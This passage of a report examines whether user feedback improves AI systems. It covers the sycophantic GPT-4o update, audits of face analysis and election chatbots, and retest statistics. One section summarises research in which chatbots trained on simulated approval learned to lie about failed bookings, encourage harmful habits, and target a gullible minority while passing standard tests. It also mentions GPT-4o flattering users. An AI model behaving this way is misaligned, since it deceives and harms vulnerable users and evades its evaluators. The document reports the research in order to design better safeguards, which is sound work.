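- Staff give more weight to what expert testers notice in conversation.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

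The first promise matters most, because the testers had noticed a problem and OpenAI released the update anyway. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. An auditor could ask which three releases testers objected to most recently and what happened to each.

### Models trained on simulated approval

Six months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown how much further training on approval could go. (This is a different team from the OpenAI researchers who replayed stored conversations.) They used a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and created about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

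| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants support for a harmful habit | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| Someone wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk the person out of the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
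| Someone asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

A second AI model played the user and rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the team ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The team gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the untrained model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests included no users like the 2%.

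Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data sometimes helped. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, and the filter didn't catch this.

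The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a minority who reward harm, but not how large that minority is among real users or whether their messages would identify them as clearly. Williams and colleagues call one of the four situations unrealistic. They repeated the main result on Google models with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are still small compared with today's leading models. They didn't test real people, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would have been unethical.

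Later evidence from real users shows milder problems. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, and OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered people, but neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable users, or described testing for one. Han and colleagues found the largest rises in hearts in conversations involving role-play, relationship support and companionship. They didn't compare different kinds of users, so they could have missed a model that behaved badly with only a few of them.

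### Can comments in conversations improve a model?

A comment such as "No, my letter says 30 days" contains more information than a thumbs-down, but two research teams have reached different conclusions about whether that makes it more useful for fixing an answer.

Liu and colleagues took real conversations in which a user had expressed dissatisfaction. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each original question, one from the question alone and one from the question, the old answer and the user's comment. A reward model chose the answer written with the comment 48% of the time when it was also given the comment, and 19% of the time when it was not.

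They also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers at a time. This table gives the models' scores on two benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests. LMSYS and WildChat are public collections of conversations.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, no comments | MT-Bench, with comments | WildBench, no comments | WildBench, with comments |
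|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Comments helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to infer wishes the user hasn't stated may follow such requests less closely.

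In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that comments do help and that AI judges fail to notice. Their first experiment used faults they had planted themselves. They took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had a model spoil each one in four ways, for example by leaving out an essential detail or reversing a condition. A large or a small model then revised the spoiled answer, with or without a comment. Because the researchers knew what was wrong, an AI judge could check whether the revision had fixed it:

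| Comment the model received | Large model fixed the fault | Small model fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The second experiment used 1,000 comments from real conversations. An AI model first removed about half of them because they expressed personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. With comments, the share of issues resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

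When a judge compared the two revisions directly, it often chose the wrong one. In the real conversations where only the revision written with the comment resolved the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, though some of the other verdicts were ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions written without comments contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored. If this explanation is right, Liu and colleagues' reward model may have undervalued comments too.

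The results from real conversations are much less certain than those from planted faults. To check the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had resolved the issue, people assessed a sample themselves. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real comments, based on 63 cases. For example, if the judge and the human each said "resolved" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.24 would then mean they agreed on about 76% of cases, and 0.81 would mean about 94%. The low agreement on real comments also makes the 34% and 54% figures doubtful, because those verdicts determined which revision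 the judge should have preferred.

On real conversations, the measure also counts a new answer as a success if it does what the commenter wanted, even if the commenter was wrong. For example, if a claimant wrongly insisted that she had 60 days to appeal, an answer that agreed with her would count as a success.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers, and they expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't shown that it does. Liu and colleagues trained models and got mixed results. A comment may therefore help a model fix the answer it refers to without teaching the model much that is useful for other answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for training models directly on users' follow-up messages. In its examples, messages unrelated to the model's answer had almost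 no effect on training, which addresses the problem of irrelevant comments but not mistaken ones.

The agency can use comments without settling this dispute. Someone who knows the rules should first check whether the comment is right, then give the model the confirmed correction. The same person, or a judge model given the rules, should choose between the old and new answers.

### A release procedure

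However small the repair, the agency should take the same steps before everyone receives it.

1. **Store each confirmed report as a regression test.** The test should include the exact conversation, the right answer, the rule it comes from, and what counts as a pass. Staff should remove the claimant's details and ask for permission to keep her words, or write a similar question themselves. They should also keep a few rewordings away from whoever makes the repair, because it is easy to write an instruction that works only for the wordings in front of you.
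2. **Test each change alone and all of them together.** OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked good separately. At Anthropic, three separate changes affected different users at different times, which looked like a general decline and made the causes hard to find.
3. **Test for side effects.** Staff should rerun the whole collection of regression tests, in every language the chatbot offers, and add questions on which a flattering answer would be wrong. A developer whose model gives personal advice should also study its effect on people. The experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with participants in the US, the UK and India, measured both how the model behaved and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed.
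4. **Let testers stop the release.** Two or three experienced caseworkers should spend an hour with the new version. If one of them objects, a named manager has to investigate and record the reason for going ahead or not.
5. **Release it to a few people first.** The agency might give the new version to a tenth of its chatbot users for a week, and have staff read a random sample of the conversations.
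6. **Keep a way back.** Before release, staff save the complete old version, decide what would make them return to it, and practise doing so.

The first step needs a rule for random failures. Suppose the agency has 200 regression tests and the chatbot passes each one 99% of the time. If staff run every test once, the chance that all 200 pass is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so most releases would fail even if nothing had got worse. Staff should instead run each test several times on both versions and compare the pass rates. They shouldn't repeat a failed test until it passes. For a fault that could expose someone's file, a single confirmed failure should stop the release.

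A limited release also catches only some faults. A fault that affects 0.1% of conversations has only a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 300 conversations, a tenth of the agency's weekly traffic. Someone also has to recognise the fault, and the small group who tried the new GPT-4o liked it. Serious but rare faults therefore need their own tests before anyone outside receives the change.

The chatbot's old version includes its instructions, documents, filters and settings as well as the vendor's model. A vendor may retire a model soon after replacing it, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the old one available for a few months. Restoring the scoring model's old version is easy, but it doesn't reverse the refusals that caseworkers made while using the new one. Staff should use the model version recorded with each claim to find the refused claims and decide them again.

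## Testing whether feedback changed the system's behaviour

A regression test shows whether a chatbot now gives the right answers to the questions staff have stored. It doesn't show whether the chatbot has become more reliable on other questions, or whether anyone's report led to the change.

### What would count as proof

Suppose the benefits agency tells its chatbot's vendor that the language model often misreads dates, and the vendor later releases a new version. To make a strong case that the report improved the model, the agency would need to do four things:

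1. Run the same test before and after the change. Staff keep the questions, settings and marking rules the same, and graders don't know which version wrote each answer.
2. Run it on a comparison system whose developer received no report. Models often improve for other reasons, and the comparison shows how much improvement to expect anyway.
3. Keep the test from the developer, who might otherwise repair only the wordings in it.
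4. Repeat the test a few months later, because an update can bring a fault back.

The before-and-after test is the minimum. On its own, it can show that a fault has become rarer but not why.

### The before-and-after calculation

In this invented example, the old version misreads the date in 40 of 1,000 trials and the new version in 22 of 1,000. The failure rate falls from 4.0% to 2.2%, which is 1.8 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of trials, the 95% interval for the fall is:

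(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*₂)

This gives 1.8 ± 1.5, or about 0.3 to 3.3 points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the new version might have removed most of the failures or hardly any.

The formula assumes 1,000 independent trials. If staff asked 50 questions 20 times each, they would learn less, because a model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again. With *m* attempts per question and a correlation of *ρ* between attempts at the same question, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (*m*−1)*ρ*). If *m* is 20 and *ρ* is 0.2, the interval becomes more than twice as wide and includes zero. Staff can usually recover some of the lost precision by using the same 50 questions in both rounds and calculating the fall for each question.

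A comparison system makes the result more informative but less precise. Suppose another vendor's model, whose developer received no report, went from 40 failures to 32 over the same period, an improvement of 0.8 points. Subtracting that from the original system's 1.8 points leaves 1.0 point of improvement beyond what would have happened anyway.

| Test | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
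| 1,000 independent trials of each version | 1.8 points | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| 50 questions asked 20 times each, with *ρ* = 0.2 | 1.8 points | −1.5 to 5.1 |
| With a comparison system, 1,000 trials per test | 1.0 point | −1.2 to 3.2 |
| With a comparison system, 10,000 trials per test | 1.0 point | 0.3 to 1.7 |

A thousand trials per test were too few for the agency to tell whether its report had made any difference, but 10,000 were enough, and a script can easily run that many.

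### Why fewer complaints prove little

A drop in the complaints the agency already has on file doesn't by itself show that a repair worked, because complaints can fall for other reasons.

Complaints may fall because people have given up. A claimant who leaves the chatbot after three wrong answers and phones the office instead will no longer complain about the chatbot. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between complaining about a service that gets worse ("voice") and leaving it ("exit"). Wu (2026) uses this distinction in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of protests by ChatGPT users.

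Report counts can also change because use of the system changes. Suppose the chatbot's weekly conversations fall from 3,000 to 2,000 and weekly reports fall from 13 to 9. Reports are down by almost a third, but there are slightly more per conversation than before.

Spikes in complaints often go away on their own. If the agency gets 13 reports in an average week and they arrive independently, about two weeks a year will have 20 or more by chance. Managers are most likely to act after one of those weeks, and the next week's count will probably be closer to 13 whatever they do.

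### Face-analysis companies that researchers named

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, the best-known retest of commercial AI products, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the test again in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named.

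| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
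| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, though neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

This is strong evidence that the named companies' products improved, but weaker evidence that naming the companies caused this. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because its founder had read Gender Shades and responded to it publicly.

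The researchers had not given the companies the test photos, but they had published enough detail to rebuild the set. IBM did so and announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, which shows why an outsider should choose the scoring rules.

The improvement didn't show whether such software was fair in other uses. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. During the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal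 law regulated the technology. Two years later, Microsoft announced it would withdraw gender classification from its face-analysis service.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used random assignment to test whether YouTube acts on feedback from individual users. Raji and Buolamwini had not been able to choose at random which companies to name.

For *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended YouTube videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then used a model trained on people's judgements of similarity to measure how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Screen Rant reports that the data covered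 over half a billion recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Pressing "Dislike" prevented 12 of every 100 unwanted recommendations that would otherwise have appeared. What each button press sent was chosen at random, so differences between the volunteers are unlikely to explain the results.

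The Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* reports that YouTube told the *New York Times* its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. YouTube also said Mozilla had not considered how its systems work. The first objection is partly valid, since a person who rejects one cookery video may still want others. The second matters less, because the experiment measured what people saw, regardless of how YouTube produced it.

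A later test got a very different result for the "Not interested" button. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of that topic. Pressing the button repeatedly removed 88% of the videos on that topic from the home page but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The automated accounts had much simpler histories than real people, and YouTube may have changed its system between the studies. The researchers also surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed.

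Both studies tested whether feedback changes what one person sees. Neither shows whether YouTube used that feedback to improve recommendations for everyone.

### Retesting chatbots' answers about elections

Election questions suit retests because officials publish the right answers. The test closest to the ideal took place in Germany in 2024. For *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch sent 817 prompts to four models and collected 598,717 responses. It told the companies about the faults it had found before two state elections on 1 September, then checked for changes before a third on 22 September.

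Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 35% of election questions in August and about 80% later. Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models showed no improvement, so an industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain Copilot's change. But all the companies had received reports, so there was no system without feedback to compare against, and Microsoft may already have been planning stronger safeguards.

A system can give fewer wrong answers by blocking more questions, even if the answers it does give are no better. AlgorithmWatch found clear errors in about 5–10% of the answers Copilot gave. If that rate was the same in August, wrong answers fell from about 3–7% of all questions to 1–2%. The share of questions that got no answer more than doubled. For a benefits agency, the increase in unanswered questions could do more harm than the drop in wrong answers does good.

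Publicizing a system's errors doesn't always lead to a measurable improvement. In January 2024, election officials and other experts judged 51% of 130 answers from five models inaccurate. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* describes how reporters asked the same questions in mid-March, after publishing the results, and 52% of the answers were inaccurate. With so few answers, a fall of up to about 11 points could have gone unnoticed, but some of the worst errors remained, including instructions for using a text-message voting service that doesn't exist.

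Other models have improved without any known report to their developers. States United's *AI and Elections* gives error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in a preliminary round in late 2025, and 0% for both in early 2026. If someone had complained to both companies between the rounds, the complaint would have seemed very effective. The answers also had gaps that an error rate doesn't measure. States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked who was running for governor, its list was incomplete almost 90% of the time.

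The latest case is much less well documented. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated. For Copilot, the rate was one in four. NPR covered the findings on 2 November (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Microsoft responded that it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*).

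Only Microsoft has reported that improvement, and its statement gave no figures or date, so the changes may have come before or after the October test. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers 2,400 responses from six models, but it can't confirm Microsoft's claim because it used other questions and didn't include Copilot. To check the claim, someone would have to ask Copilot the October questions again, with the dates updated for the next election, and mark the answers by the same rules. Even if the answers improved, user feedback might not be the cause, because the non-profit Democracy Works planned to supply verified election data to the largest AI platforms during the 2026 campaign.

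The tester also needs to use the same product as the public. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three. The company objected that part of the October test had gone through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared the two and found similar answers on the web. In Germany, the two versions of Gemini differed greatly. It gave inaccurate answers 45% to 60% of the time through the developer interface, but the public version blocked nearly all election questions.

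### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Complaints filled a ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, chief executive Sam Altman had by that Sunday promised to bring GPT-4o back and called removing it so suddenly a mistake. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others had lost a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn these grievances into a protest.

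Paying users could verify this change without a statistical test, because they could see GPT-4o in the menu again. But OpenAI had only restored a model it already had, as it did when it withdrew the sycophantic update that April. Improving a new model in response to feedback is harder, and outsiders can't check it as easily.

OpenAI (2026) said in January that the protesters' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and options for adjusting warmth. Users can see the options, but the announcement gave no test results for the personality. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February. That percentage is hard to interpret if it includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts under the protest's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, but this isn't a count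 of protesters, since one person can write many posts.

Before testing whether a complaint led to a repair, someone has to work out what the complaint was about. Many protesters said the newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each, and had an AI system score the replies out of 10:

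| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 (no significant difference) |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the AI judge's empathy scores may not measure the warmth people missed, and GPT-5-mini was not the main model that replaced GPT-4o. But the results show how a test could miss a real complaint, since a company that relied only on these scores would have found nothing to fix.

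### How the routes compare

This table ranks the routes by the strength of the published evidence that feedback changed a system, not by how useful they are. For example, a researcher who reports a security hole can often check the repair in a minute, but the result rarely becomes public.

| Route | Best evidence of change | Who checked it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and feedback buttons | YouTube showed people fewer videos like those they rejected; Meta's chatbot earned more hearts after training on them | Outside researchers for YouTube, Meta for its chatbot | Strong that behaviour changed, weak that it improved for everyone |
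| Audits by outsiders | Error rates fell at three named face-analysis companies; Copilot blocked more election questions | The auditors | Fairly strong, but without a clean comparison |
| Public protest | GPT-4o returned | Any paying user could | Strong for the return, weak for later models |
| Appeals | Insurers and platforms reversed many individual decisions | Mostly the organisations, with some official reviews | Strong for individual cases, weak for the systems behind them |
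| Complaints and lawsuits over false statements | Some statements stopped appearing, while others returned | Complainants and journalists | Weak |
| Problem reports | Users' complaints helped OpenAI and Anthropic find faults that they then reversed | The companies | Weak, because several kinds of evidence arrived together |
| Bug bounties | Companies report payments and some repairs | Mostly the companies | Weak |
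| User research | Anthropic built a dashboard after interviews with users | Anthropic | Weak |
| Bias contests | Entrants found new faults in Twitter's cropping tool, which the company was already removing | The contest's judges checked the faults | Very weak |

Ratings rank highest because companies and researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a system. Organisations could test the other routes much more rigorously than most have.

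### Was it the feedback, or the pressure?

Even when a system clearly improves after a complaint, the company may have acted because of publicity, the law or lost customers. The reason hardly matters to the person harmed, but an organisation deciding whether to pay for a reporting channel needs to know whether it would work without those pressures.

In the face-analysis case, the effect of private feedback is almost impossible to separate from the effect of publicity. The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017, and the *New York Times* covered them the following February. IBM had updated results ready for the study's public presentation that month, so it had started work before the press coverage, but it also knew that publication was coming. Naming several competitors together may have added to the pressure, since none would want to be the last to improve.

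A plausible explanation is that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because it was losing customers. It restored the model only for people who paid, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI could still learn from the complaints what those customers wanted, which it could not have learned from a list of cancellations. Legal pressure can matter too. The Munich publishers had already complained to Google about false AI summaries when a court ordered it to stop, so the order added legal pressure that their complaint had lacked.

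The Proof News retest shows that publicity alone isn't enough to change a system's behaviour. A private report isn't enough either, since only one of the companies that AlgorithmWatch contacted visibly responded before the next election.

The benefits agency could test whether its reports to the vendor lead to fixes by delaying some of them at random. Suppose it has confirmed 40 minor faults in the language model, such as clumsy translations of office names. It reports 20, chosen at random, and holds back the other 20 for two months, without publishing any of the 40. It then tests them all again. Serious faults have to stay out of the experiment because the agency should report those immediately.

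If the vendor has repaired 12 of the 20 reported faults (60%) and 4 of the 20 unreported ones (20%) have also disappeared, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 68. Publicity, new laws and general improvements in the model would have affected both halves alike, so the reports are the most likely cause of the difference. If both halves had improved equally, the agency would have no evidence that its reports were helping, and it might do better to negotiate a repair deadline in the vendor's next contract.
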